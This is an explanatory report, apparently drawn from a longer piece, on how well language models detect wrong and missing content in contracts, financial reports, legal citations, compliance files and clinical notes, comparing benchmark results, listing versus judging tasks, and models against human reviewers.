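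One possible reason is caution, since a model that avoids false alarms will also omit some real issues. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found this pattern in a test of whether models notice wrong citations in court opinions and legal briefs. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest false alarm rate, flagging only 4.1% of the sound citations in court opinions, but on the hard cases it found fewer wrong citations than two versions of the smaller Sonnet. GPT-4o, by far the oldest of these models, had the highest recall on the hard cases in court opinions, 60.6%, but also raised more false alarms.

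Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. In the same test, raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort increased its recall on hard cases from 48.5% to 59.8% in court opinions and from 64% to 82% in briefs. Comparing two models from published scores therefore requires knowing the reasoning effort used for each.

### Which kinds of issue do models find?

FinED-Bench gives the most detailed breakdown by type of error. This benchmark by He and colleagues contains 973 mostly Chinese financial documents with 4,123 planted errors of 15 types. The models it tested are old (the main experiments date from May 2025, and GPT-4o performed best), so the absolute scores are weak evidence about current models. The differences between error types are more likely to have lasted.

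| Type of error | Example | GPT-4o recall |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible date | "April 31" | 91% |
| Wrong unit | A project lasting "180 hours", where the original had days | 90% |
| Contradictory dates | Bids opened the day before the submission deadline | 80% |
| Inconsistent numbers | A tax rate of 6% in one place and 8% in another | 60% |
| Conflicting clauses | One article forbids early termination and the next allows it | 43% |
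| Wrong legal reference | A definition that cites the wrong statute | 27% |
| Calculation error | Parts that do not add up to the stated total | 22% |
| Ambiguous wording | An exception for unspecified "special circumstances" | 0% |

Numeric errors are among both the most and the least often caught in this table. An impossible date or a wrong unit is visible in a single phrase, and GPT-4o caught nine in ten of these. To catch a wrong total, the model has to try adding up the parts and get the sum right. Lovering and colleagues found the same difficulty with the long tables in published financial reports. Both studies gave the models only a prompt and the document. An agent that can run code might do far better, since adding up a column is trivial for a program, but it would still have to choose which columns to add.

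Structural issues are the hardest kind in FIND, and Kensho still lists them as a weakness after testing the newer models, but they were one of the areas where models did best on the Chinese standards. The two tests use "structural" for different kinds of error. In the standards, it usually means something like a section in the wrong order or a badly named heading, which anyone who knows the rules can see on the page. In FIND, it may mean a sentence that sends the reader to Table 3 for figures on part-time work when Table 3 is about occupations, an error that a reader would notice only by checking the table. Wang and colleagues report the same weakness in their own data, where models had more trouble with errors that required them to compare sections or judge whether a term matched its definition.

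Legal citations show the same contrast within a single kind of issue. Models caught nearly all of the easy wrong citations. In the hard cases, the citation names the right case but points to the wrong passage, so a model has to check whether the passage supports the author's claim. Recall on these ranged from 36.5% to 60.6% in court opinions and from 51.5% to 82.7% in briefs, depending on the model.

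Models are least reliable at finding issues that call for legal or professional judgement. In *ContractEval*, GPT-4.1 mini had an F1 score of around 0.9 for finding the clause that names the governing law, and close to zero for uncapped liability and joint ownership of intellectual property. Governing-law clauses appear in most contracts and use much the same words. A clause that leaves liability uncapped is rarer and may be a short exception to a cap set elsewhere. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), which altered more than 7,500 contracts in ten ways, also found that models often miss subtler flaws.

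The security audits show a similar pattern. Scores averaged 94% on the easiest level, where the model looks for a gap in a single document, and 50% on the hardest, where it must decide whether an ambiguous fact is serious enough to report. On three of the hardest tasks, the six models averaged below 28%. The scores also penalise extra findings, so low recall explains only part of the drop. Gurnaney chose those tasks because reasonable auditors would disagree about them, so a low score partly reflects disagreement with whoever wrote the answer key.

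### How models compare with human reviewers

FinED-Bench is one of the few tests in which people and models looked for the same errors. Two second-year finance students reviewed a random sample of 100 documents.

| Errors requiring | GPT-4o recall | Students' recall | GPT-4o precision | Students' precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 79% | 61% | 39% | 83% |
| Financial knowledge | 52% | 45% | 43% | 85% |
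| Financial reasoning | 57% | 44% | 28% | 85% |

GPT-4o found more of the errors than the students did in all three groups, but the students were right far more often when they reported something. GPT-4o also wrote the planted errors and filtered out those it classed as unsuitable before human experts made the final selection. That probably raised its recall, so the comparison is not good evidence that models passed human recall in 2025. Every other model in the main experiment found fewer errors than the students in all three groups. The researchers tested GPT-5 only on a separate English set of 56 documents, where its recall was 50%. That set has no human score for comparison.

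Two sophomores are also a weak human baseline. On the Chinese standards, where experts took part, people found 83% of the issues and the best model found 52%. Dividing the work among specialised agents raised GPT-5.5 only to 73%. These results are the best evidence that trained reviewers still find more than models, at least on documents with unfamiliar drafting rules. The comparison is weaker for contracts. Liu and colleagues describe the better models of 2025 as approaching the level of junior legal assistants, but they did not score any human reviewers.

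Models find errors that people have missed. GPT-5 found real errors in the FIND documents, which their authors had already checked. People have limited time for this work. Experts told Lovering and colleagues that checking the tables in a document such as an annual report takes about four hours on average. A model can check every table in every draft.

However, a model can find errors that people missed without finding all the errors that people would have found. The clearest example is the published financial reports in Lovering and colleagues' study. GPT-5 reported about four additional errors per document, and experts confirmed about two of them. Yet the best models found at most 11% of the errors that analysts had already identified in the same collection. A company that replaced its analysts with one of those models would have lost most of the findings it used to get, despite gaining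 some new ones. Nobody has published the same comparison for the models of late 2026, which would probably find more of the analysts' errors, especially if they could run code.

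## Why do models judge a named issue better than they list every issue?

A compliance officer can show a model one passage from a 200-page technical file and ask whether the passage breaks a particular rule, or she can give it the whole file and ask for every breach. Models do much better at the first task because someone else has already picked out the passage and they only have to judge it. To list every breach, a model also has to find each possible breach and decide when the list is finished.

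### Judging one excerpt against one article

AIReg-Bench, by Marino and colleagues, tests only how well models judge a named issue. A model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk AI systems, such as credit scoring and exam proctoring, and was instructed to describe a breach in about two-thirds of them. Each excerpt was paired with one article of the AI Act, such as the one on human oversight. Three legal experts rated every excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely), and ten models then did the same.

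Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the experts on most measures. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.856 with the experts' median ratings, where 1 would mean an identical order, and were within one point of the median on all but 7 excerpts. The experts agreed only moderately with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.651 (read on the same scale as Cohen's kappa). One credit-scoring excerpt received ratings of 1, 5 and 5.

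These models are from 2025, and current ones probably judge at least as well. But the test doesn't measure how many breaches a model would find in a whole file, because it supplies both the passage and the article to check it against.

Some models were also too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini rated 54.2% of the excerpts above the experts' median and only 1.7% below it. Telling GPT-4o to be "harsh" and "critical" made it less lenient but worsened its agreement with the experts on every other measure. In a live review, such leniency causes missed findings because a model would not list a breach it had judged compliant.

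### A list as a series of choices

Chen and colleagues gave the same models both tasks on the same items. Let *V* be all the candidates and *S\** the ones that belong on the list. In judging, the model sees one candidate from *V* and says whether it belongs to *S\**. In listing, the model writes its own list *Ŝ*, which should be identical to *S\**. The score for a list is

F1 = 2 |*Ŝ* ∩ *S\**| / (|*Ŝ*| + |*S\**|),

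or twice the number of correct entries, divided by the combined length of the two lists. This is the same **F1** score as in the contract tests, and it is low if either precision or recall is low. For the technical file, with 14 correct findings out of 16 and 20 real issues, F1 = 28/36 = 0.78. Judging gets an F1 score too, based on which candidates the model accepts.

A model writes a list one item at a time. The probability that it writes the items *e*₁ to *e*ₖ and then ends the list is

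P(*e*₁) × P(*e*₂ | *e*₁) × … × P(*e*ₖ | *e*₁, …, *e*ₖ₋₁) × P(stop | *e*₁, …, *e*ₖ).

When a model lists issues, each choice it makes, including when to stop, depends on what it has already written. An issue can therefore be missing because the model never chose it or because the list ended too soon.

Even a small chance of stopping early can leave a long list incomplete. Suppose a model could recognise all 20 issues in the technical file but had a 5% chance of ending the list after each finding. It would reach the twentieth issue 38% of the time (0.95¹⁹). The 5% is invented, and a real model's chance of stopping changes as the list grows. A model that judges a single passage doesn't face this problem because it doesn't have to decide when to end a list.

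### The gap on lists with a known answer

To get a complete answer key, Chen and colleagues compared the two tasks on word lists and computed the correct answers with a program. Each of the 240 items had 15 English words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter" or "ends in s". In the listing task, the model had to write down every word that followed the rule. In the judging task, it answered yes or no for each word separately.

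The main comparison used four sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family from 2024. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learns in training.

| Parameters | Listing F1 | Judging F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| 7 billion | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| 14 billion | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| 72 billion | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.29 |

Larger models did better at both tasks, but models of every size scored lower at listing than at judging. Two small Llama models had narrower gaps between the two scores, of 0.13 and 0.19. On lists of whole numbers with rules such as "is prime", the Qwen models scored 0.94 to 1.00 at judging but only 0.66 to 0.79 at listing.

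These models are now very old, but much newer ones also had the gap when they answered without reasoning (working through the problem in writing first). GPT-5.1 scored 0.67 at listing words and 0.93 at judging them, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.88 and 0.96.

### What causes the gap

The models knew the rules. When Chen and colleagues asked for the rule as a short computer program and ran the program on the list, even the smallest Qwen model scored 0.999. The wording of the request explains only part of the gap between judging and listing. Across four versions of the listing prompt, the 14-billion-parameter model scored between 0.46 and 0.57, well below its 0.76 for judging.

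Another possible explanation is that chat models are trained to give short answers and therefore stop listing too early. Chen and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model before and after chat training and found almost identical listing scores (0.384 and 0.382). The version without chat training listed too many words, averaging 8.5 when about 4.9 were correct, so it was choosing wrong words as well as missing right ones.

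The most informative test changed the form of the answer. The model had to mark every word on the list true or false, so it no longer had to decide which words to write down or when to stop. This raised F1 by 0.09, 0.02 and 0.13 for the three smaller Qwen models, which left most of the gap in place. A similar comparison included the 72-billion model:

| Parameters | List the matching words | Label every word in one answer | One question per word |
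|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| 14 billion | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| 72 billion | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The smaller models were less accurate whenever they had to make many judgements in one answer. The largest model could make 15 judgements at once almost as well as one at a time, and did badly only when it was free to leave words out. If current models behave the same way, an itemised review, which requires a verdict on every candidate issue, should catch much of what a model misses when it chooses what to list.

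Having the 72-billion-parameter model repeat the free list 16 times and merging the results raised its recall from 54% to 84%, while asking about each word separately gave about 98%.

### Stopping early in longer tasks

Agents also sometimes stop too soon in security audits. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a test on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The agents had to find flaws that human auditors had already reported, repair them, or exploit them to drain the funds. They did best at exploiting flaws, a task that clearly ends once the funds are drained. When asked to find flaws, they sometimes stopped after one instead of auditing all the code.

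According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, the best agent detected 45.6% of the flaws. Hints about a flaw's location raised the success rate for exploiting it from 63% to 96%. The benchmark's developers concluded, in a passage quoted in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), that the main bottleneck is discovery, not repair. The detection rate is out of date, because the agents date from early 2026 and current ones are much better at security work. Exploiting a flaw is also a different task from judging whether one exists. Still, the effect of the hints suggests that the agents often could have dealt with a flaw but had not found it.

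Knowing when to stop is harder if nobody knows how long the list should be. *DeepSearchQA* (2026) tests research agents on requests such as naming every mRNA vaccine clinical trial that began in 2024, and calls deciding when to stop perhaps the most critical ability they need.

Reporting one issue may make a model less likely to report another. Xue (2026), in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, gave two models records of an AI agent's actions that contained zero, one or two breaches of stated rules. The prompt allowed several findings. In five of six combinations of model and type of record, the model was less likely to report a given breach when the record contained a second one. The median drop was 27 percentage points, and three drops remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The models may have stopped looking after finding one breach,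 or the second breach may have made the first harder to recognise.

DeepSeek-v4-Pro named both breaches more often than GLM-5, but it did so partly by flagging almost everything. It reported problems in 98 of 100 clean records, its precision was 15%, and it gave exactly the right pair in only 21 of 100 records with two breaches. In an earlier version of the test, the prompt for trading records stated that exactly one record had been altered, though the alteration could break two rules. GLM-5 did not report both breaches in any of 60 such tasks. A prompt that hints at how many problems there are may therefore lead a model to report fewer of them.

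### Why nobody can challenge a missing entry

Once a model has written an incomplete list, a second reviewer might be expected to complete it. Chen and colleagues argue that this reviewer can never be sure of having done so, even with a perfect ability to judge any candidate it thinks of:

1. A reviewer can judge only candidates that it can name.
2. A wrong entry is already on the list, so checking the entries one by one will expose it.
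3. A missing entry is not on the list, so the reviewer has to think of it before checking it.
4. The reviewer can't check every candidate outside the list, and nobody has told it how many entries there should be.
5. Two different correct answers could therefore agree on everything the reviewer checked and differ on something it did not check.

The reviewer would see the same evidence whether or not the list was complete, so it could not certify that nothing was missing. To find a missing entry, it would have to do the listing task again.

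The argument is sound, and it applies to people as much as to models. For documents, the premise most open to dispute is that the reviewer can't check everything outside the list. A model could compare each paragraph of a 1,000-paragraph technical file with a rule, so checking everything is realistic for breaches contained in a single paragraph. It is much less realistic for contradictions, which involve at least two paragraphs, because 1,000 paragraphs form 499,500 pairs.

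The reviewer may also have outside information about what the list should contain. Chen and colleagues accept that a known total or a checklist can show that something is missing, though not always what. If the officer knew that the technical file had 20 issues, she would know that a list with 14 real findings was six short, but she would still have to find the six.

Chen and colleagues measured the difference by giving models lists of synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Some lists were intact, some had two wrong words added, and some had two correct words removed. The models had to identify which words to delete or add.

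| Parameters | Added words caught | Removed words recovered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 71% | 10% | 7.1 |
| 14 billion | 86% | 15% | 5.8 |
| 72 billion | 86% | 38% | 2.3 |

The two smaller models detected wrong words added to a list 6 to 7 times as often as they detected correct words removed from one. The models did propose new words, as Chen and colleagues note, but most of the proposals were wrong. The 72-billion-parameter model recovered more of the removed words, but it also proposed about 5.5 unsupported additions for every intact list. WordNet leaves out some genuine synonyms, so the true precision of these proposals was probably somewhat higher.

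Chen and colleagues then gave GPT-5.1 the simpler word lists, with all 15 candidates in view. It caught 94% of the wrong inclusions and recovered 64% of the omissions, which looks far more balanced. But it also proposed deletions from 64% of the intact lists and additions to 54%. Subtracting these false alarm rates leaves 30 percentage points for wrong inclusions and 9 for omissions, and the 9 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The subtraction may overcorrect for omissions, because adding any wrong word to an intact list is easier than naming the particular word that was removed. Still, the false alarms show that a high detection rate can come partly from a tendency to propose changes.

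A review that only deletes entries can therefore raise a list's score without making it more complete. Deleting the two false alarms on the technical file raises F1 from 0.78 to 0.82 but recovers none of the missed findings.

Chen and colleagues also report evidence from a working system that wrote school test questions and their answer keys. The faults that an automated grader reported in the keys included 316 missing answers and 33 wrongly included ones. When it regraded the same fill-in questions, the grader repeated only 25% of its "fail" verdicts. The ratio of about ten to one is therefore weak evidence, though it is consistent with the experiments.

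### Can a model complete its own list?

If models judge issues better than they list them, an obvious fix is to have a model write many lists, merge them, and judge each entry. Chen and colleagues predicted that this would close the gap. They collected ten lists from each Qwen model and had the same model accept or reject every entry.

The prediction failed. F1 fell for three of the four models and rose only from 0.19 to 0.21 for the 14-billion-parameter model. The ten lists together contained at most 55% of the correct words, so judging could not recover the rest. The models were also poor at judging their own suggestions, many of which were wrong but close to correct. These scores appear to come from the synonym task, although the paper's caption assigns them to the word lists.

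Although the 7-billion-parameter model's F1 fell after the repair because precision got worse, its recall rose from 34% with one list to 49%. A compliance officer who cares mainly about missed findings might accept that trade, but not when the model still misses half the answers.

The same approach worked much better on real documents in a separate study. Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, asked models to list components such as sensors and actuators from descriptions of technical systems in 100 patents. With one request, the models found 65.6% of the components on average. Merging the answers to four differently worded requests for the complete list raised this to 92.1%, and the models then voted on which candidates to keep.

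The four requests found less than the 98.6% expected if they were independent, so some components were consistently harder to find than others, as with o3's repeated runs on scientific papers. The result was probably better than for synonyms because a patent names its components in the text, while a synonym has to come from the model's memory. Compliance issues are in between. For example, the technical file contains the two accuracy figures but no statement that they disagree.

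### What reasoning changes

Most of Chen and colleagues' results come from models that answered without reasoning first. Turning on reasoning, even at a low setting, raised GPT-5.1's score for listing words from 0.67 to 0.98 and nearly closed its gap between judging and listing. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.96, with a gap of 0.04. A model that can write notes can check the 15 words one by one before it answers, which turns listing into a series of judgements.

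This works when there is a short rule to apply to each candidate. Chen and colleagues also tried a task without one, in which a model reads a description of a program and writes tests to check whether an attempt at it is correct. Without reasoning, the Qwen models judged individual programs well (F1 of 0.74 to 0.90), but only 19% to 42% of the correct programs passed their tests. The tests often checked for the wrong output or for a requirement the model had made up. For example, a function that separates groups of brackets had to return an error message for malformed input to pass one set of tests, though the description never mentioned this.

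Reasoning raised the F1 of Opus's tests from 0.65 to 0.86 and cut the gap with judging from 0.27 to 0.10. With reasoning, the F1 of GPT-5.1's tests fell from 0.56 to 0.48, a change small enough to be due to chance.

Outside evidence improved the tests more than self-checking improved the synonym lists. Discarding every set of tests that rejected a program known to be correct cut wrongful rejections from between 58% and 92% to 5% or less, but left only 5% to 39% of the sets. Running the known-correct program to replace the wrong expected outputs made 3 to 11 times as many sets usable. A compliance reviewer rarely has an equivalent, such as a second copy of the technical file known to be free of issues.

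An incomplete list can do further damage if other software relies on it. Chen and colleagues trained a small model by rewarding answers that appeared in a key written by another model. The training would have looked successful if judged by that key, but it produced lower accuracy than training on the correct key. Accuracy was 1.9 points lower on number problems, where the model-written key had 93% recall, and 18.5 points lower on synonyms, where it had 51% recall. The synonym figures are less reliable because WordNet has gaps.

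### From word lists to documents

The word lists isolate the problem well, but they are much simpler than a contract or a technical file. There are only 15 candidates, all of them visible, and anyone can apply the rule. A document isn't divided into candidate issues, and a rule such as "the file must not contradict itself" gives a model no quick way to check each paragraph. Reasoning will therefore probably help less with documents than it did with the word lists. Within documents, it will probably help more with a requirement like "every test report must carry a signature" than with contradictions.

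The code tests apply less directly to compliance review. The main error in them was inventing requirements, which in a review would cause false alarms more often than missed findings. They still show that reasoning does not fix every task in which a model has to work out for itself what to check.

A model that judges single passages well may still do poorly on a whole document, because real issues are rare there. Suppose a model recognises 90% of real issues and wrongly flags 5% of sound passages. On a test with 500 passages of each kind, it flags 450 real issues and 25 sound passages, for a precision of 95% and an F1 of 0.92. Now suppose the same model judges every passage in a technical file of 1,000 passages, 20 of which contain one issue each. It flags 18 real issues and 49 sound passages. Recall is still 90%, but precision drops to 27% and F1 to 0.41, and the compliance officer has to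 read 67 passages to confirm 18 issues.

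## Why is missing content harder to detect than wrong content?

A model that judged every passage of a technical file perfectly would still not find a missing monitoring plan, because no passage contains the error. Documents can fail many requirements by omission. A contract can lack a clause, a filing can lack a disclosure and a manual can lack a warning, even when every sentence in the document is true and lawful. *Better Call CLAUSE* cites an American case, *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, in which the contract had no waiver of consequential damages (indirect losses such as lost profits). The omission led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than twenty times the contract's fee.

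### No passage to point at

Consider a data-processing agreement, a contract under which a supplier handles personal data for a customer. Suppose the customer's policy requires suppliers to report any data breach within 48 hours. An agreement could break that policy in at least four ways:

| What the agreement contains | What a reviewer can quote | What the reviewer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A clause that allows 30 days | The 30-day clause | Compare it with the policy |
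| A clause that requires notice but sets no deadline | The incomplete clause | Notice that it has no time limit |
| No clause about breaches | Nothing | Bring the requirement to the document and rule out every passage |
| A recital that mentions 48 hours, but no clause that sets the deadline | The recital | Recognise that the recital creates no obligation |

A recital is an opening paragraph that gives the background to a contract and usually imposes no duties itself.

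A reviewer needs only one passage to show that the 30-day clause is wrong, but has to rule out every passage, including the schedules at the back, to show that the agreement sets no deadline. A single mistake can hide the omission. Suppose the agreement has 40 passages, none of which sets a deadline, and a model has a 2% chance of wrongly accepting any one of them as setting one. The chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%. The 2% is invented, and real mistakes would cluster on passages that look relevant, such as a deadline for reporting audit results.

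To notice missing content, the reviewer also has to know what the document should contain. A 30-day deadline for reporting a breach might look slow even to someone who has never read the customer's policy, but if the agreement has no breach clause, nothing in the text looks wrong. The reviewer can get that knowledge from a checklist such as Annex IV of the AI Act, but only for the contents it lists.

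### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a very simple form of the problem. It gave models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers deleted, and asked them to list exactly what was missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to software. The inputs averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and a short, ordinary program could have solved all 4,302 tasks by comparing the two versions.

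The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on, had an average F1 of 71.2%. GPT-4o scored 42.0%, and no model scored above 40% on the software changes.

To find out whether the deletions caused the low scores, Fu and colleagues tested three of the models on inserted lines instead. All three scored about 99.5% on poetry, compared with 30% to 74% for deletions, and at least 86.2% on software, compared with 29% to 36%. Part of this gap comes from the choice of insertions, which were lines from *Harry Potter*. These are much easier to spot in code than a wrong deadline is in a contract.

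Models also scored lower when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model can recite a long deleted stretch in one go, while scattered deletions keep interrupting it. The scoring may also contribute, since the same number of false alarms lowers F1 more when there are few real deletions to find. Either way, the pattern is discouraging for compliance review, where a document may lack only one or two required items.

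Reasoning helped a little, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 63.6% to 71.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 66.9% to 69.6%. But the models wrote an average of 8,000 extra tokens when reasoning, more than the whole input.

### The explanation from attention

Fu and colleagues trace the difficulty to attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text. At each step, the model computes a list of numbers called a query, *q*, and compares it with a key, *k*, for every position in the text so far. The weight it gives to position *j* is

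exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σᵢ exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ / √*d*),

where *d* is the length of the lists and the sum runs over all the positions. An inserted line has positions of its own, so a query can match them and give them a large weight. A deleted line has no position in the edited copy, and therefore no key there for a query to match.

If this is right, marking the gaps should help. Fu and colleagues put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something, and the average F1 rose for all three models they tried:

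| Model | Gaps unmarked | Gaps marked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5% | 52.1% |

The result fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the markers also show the model how many deletions there are and where, which would make the task easier for any reader. Fu and colleagues call the explanation an initial hypothesis. The markers would not help a compliance reviewer, because anyone who could place them would already know what was missing.

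### Whether newer models have closed the gap

It is unclear how much better newer models are at detecting simple deletions. In June 2026, models from 2025 still led the official leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*. Even those models did well on number sequences, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning scored 96.0%, so the attention mechanism does not always prevent models from detecting missing content.

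Fu and colleagues warned that a high score on finding deleted lines would be weak evidence of a model's ability to review compliance. Their test supplies the complete original, but a contract reviewer has no complete version to compare the contract with.

Newer models still have trouble working out what is missing. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested whether models could decide if a conclusion followed from a set of facts and rules. In some problems the researchers had left out a necessary fact, so the right answer was that the conclusion could not be proved. On one set of long problems, GPT-5.5 gave that answer correctly 84 times. In 55 of those answers, its reasoning summary attributed the failure to specific facts, but only 34 (62%) named the missing one. The other 21 cited facts that could be proved, and the remaining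 29 answers gave no reasoning or only a vague account.

These counts are approximate because OpenAI keeps GPT-5.5's full reasoning private and a model did the sorting. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose full reasoning is public, named the missing fact in 11% of its 91 correct answers.

### Clinical notes with one fact removed

The most detailed evidence on missing content comes from medicine. Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Developers often check these notes with a second model, called a judge, which reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. The judge has to work out from the conversation what the note should contain, because it has no perfect note to compare against. A compliance reviewer similarly has to work out from a rule what a contract should contain.

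To test whether such judges notice missing facts, Fox and colleagues first needed notes known to be complete. Two public collections pair consultations with reference notes written by clinicians, which researchers commonly use as answer keys. They checked 98 of these notes against the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection, where 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts, and 7.1 in the other. The standard was strict, because a good note can leave out some of what a patient says. Even so, a judge graded against notes with this many gaps would score well for overlooking the same facts as the clinicians.

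They therefore repaired the notes and made 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a copy containing one planted error. In 298 pairs the copy lacked a fact, and in the other 202 it had an added or altered one. For each pair, they asked how often the judge rated the flawed note below the clean one:

discrimination = P(flawed scores lower) + ½ P(tie).

The best judge on missing content rated the flawed note lower in 43% of pairs and tied in 41%. Counting each tie as half a correct answer gives a score of about 0.63 (0.43 + 0.205), compared with 0.5 for guessing.

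The eight main judges covered every combination of three choices. Each judge checked either accuracy alone (whether the transcript supports everything in the note) or both accuracy and completeness (whether anything important is missing). Each gave either a yes/no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and Fox and colleagues asked each one either once or eight times.

| Judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Discrimination, added or altered content | Discrimination, missing content | Notes with missing content flagged | Clean notes flagged |
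|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes/no | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy | Yes/no | 8 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Accuracy | Score | 1 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Both | Yes/no | 1 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Both | Yes/no | 8 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Both | Score | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Both | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

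The judges' discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 on missing content. Judges instructed to look for missing content did barely better on it than the accuracy-only judges, whose poor results were expected because they had no such instruction.

Discrimination scores also overstate how well a judge would do in practice, where it has no clean copy for comparison. The last two columns show the results when a judge sees one note at a time. Fox and colleagues call detection usable if a judge flags flawed notes more often than clean ones by more than chance could explain, while flagging at most 10% of the clean ones. None of the eight judges met that standard.

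### How far the clinical result extends

The main judges all used the same GPT-family model without reasoning, to keep costs realistic. When Fox and colleagues gave a large reasoning budget to the judge that scored both accuracy and completeness, its discrimination on missing content rose from 0.57 to 0.67 on a subset of the pairs. It also improved on added and altered content, so the gap between those and missing content did not close.

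A second model family, Google's Gemini, did better on single notes. The same kind of judge flagged about 20% of notes with missing content and at most 3.6% of clean ones. That is usable by Fox and colleagues' definition, even though the judge missed about four in five of the notes with missing content. Gemini can't run with reasoning turned off, so the improvement may come from the model, the reasoning or both. Its discrimination was still far lower on missing content (0.55 and 0.68 for the two judges tried) than on added or altered content (0.95 and 0.96).

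Missing content may also be easier to detect in real notes than in constructed ones. The best of the eight judges flagged 29.9% of 87 real notes with confirmed missing content and 9.8% of 174 notes with no confirmed error. Each constructed note lacks one planted fact, but real notes tend to lack several, which gives a judge more chances to notice a problem. The finding that single-note detection was unusable therefore applies to notes with one gap and to one model family without reasoning, but the weaker performance on missing content than on wrong content holds much more widely.

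Models miss omissions much more often than wrong statements, but people may not. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, whether the message had left something out or stated something wrong. The comparison with models is loose because the physicians reviewed a different kind of text and did not have the source document, but it suggests that people miss many errors of both kinds.

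### Why the usual remedies did not help

A judge that scores notes flags those below a threshold. Raising the threshold flags more flawed notes but also more clean ones. Plotting the share of flawed notes flagged against the share of clean notes flagged at every threshold gives a curve. The area under it is 0.5 for a judge that can't tell the two groups apart and 1 for a perfect judge. For the eight judges on missing content, the area ranged from 0.503 to 0.575.

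A useful remedy has to lift the curve. Most of those that Fox and colleagues tried only moved a judge to another point on roughly the same curve, as the table shows:

- **What to check.** Telling the single yes/no judge to look for missing content raised its detection from 9.6% to 40.3%, but false alarms rose from 8.9% to 31.8%. With equal numbers of flawed and clean notes, only 56% of the notes it flagged would be flawed, compared with 50% for notes picked at random.
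- **Scoring format.** Replacing the yes/no answer with a score, for the judge that checked both things eight times, cut detection from 42.3% to 8.3% and false alarms from 32.1% to 6.5%. Both rates fell by about four-fifths.
- **Voting.** Asking the yes/no judge eight times instead of once raised detection by two points, to 42.3%, and left false alarms almost unchanged at 32.1%. Repetition can't help much if the judge overlooks the same fact each time.

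Changing the prompt's wording improved detection in one case. Fox and colleagues' company sells evaluation tools, and its commercial judge's prompt included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line did not help, but replacing it with an instruction to report missing content raised detection from 16.4% to 25.6%, while false alarms stayed at 12.1%. The judge still missed three-quarters of the flawed notes, and its discrimination was only 0.56.

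The last remedy was automatic prompt optimisation. A program tests a prompt, has a model rewrite it after reading a description of its mistakes, and keeps the versions that score better. For the best of the eight judges, the program found a prompt that passed the acceptance test on 20 consultations. But on 47 new consultations, the new prompt raised discrimination by only 0.004, and at the same false alarm rate it caught 11 of 131 flawed notes, compared with 17 for the old one. The search ran every candidate prompt without reasoning, so it doesn't show what a search with reasoning would have found.

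Fox and colleagues think these remedies failed because none gave the judge anything definite to look for. Their explanation fits the approach that did work, having the model list the facts first and then check the note for each one.

A second check may also be less likely to confirm reports of missing content. In a companion study of commercial scribes, a panel confirmed 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses but only 6.1% of the suspected missing facts. Some of the rejected reports were surely wrong, since the fact was often elsewhere in the note. But a review that keeps only findings backed by a quotation would also tend to discard real omissions, because there is no text to quote.

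### Missing terms in contracts

*Better Call CLAUSE* is one of the few contract benchmarks that report missing content separately. It planted five kinds of flaw in two collections of American contracts. Some flaws conflicted with the rest of the contract and others with the law. Each kind of flaw therefore has four miss rates, one for each combination of collection and conflict, and the table gives their average when the model had no worked example in its prompt.

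| Planted flaw | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing content | 81% | 71% | 66% | 63% |
| Misused terms | 77% | 68% | 57% | 50% |
| Ambiguity | 77% | 67% | 54% | 46% |
| Inconsistency | 73% | 62% | 54% | 56% |
| Structural flaw | 63% | 53% | 44% | 41% |

All four models overlooked missing content more often than any other type of problem. These models are now old, and current ones would probably overlook fewer problems of every type, but the ranking of problem types is consistent with the clinical results.

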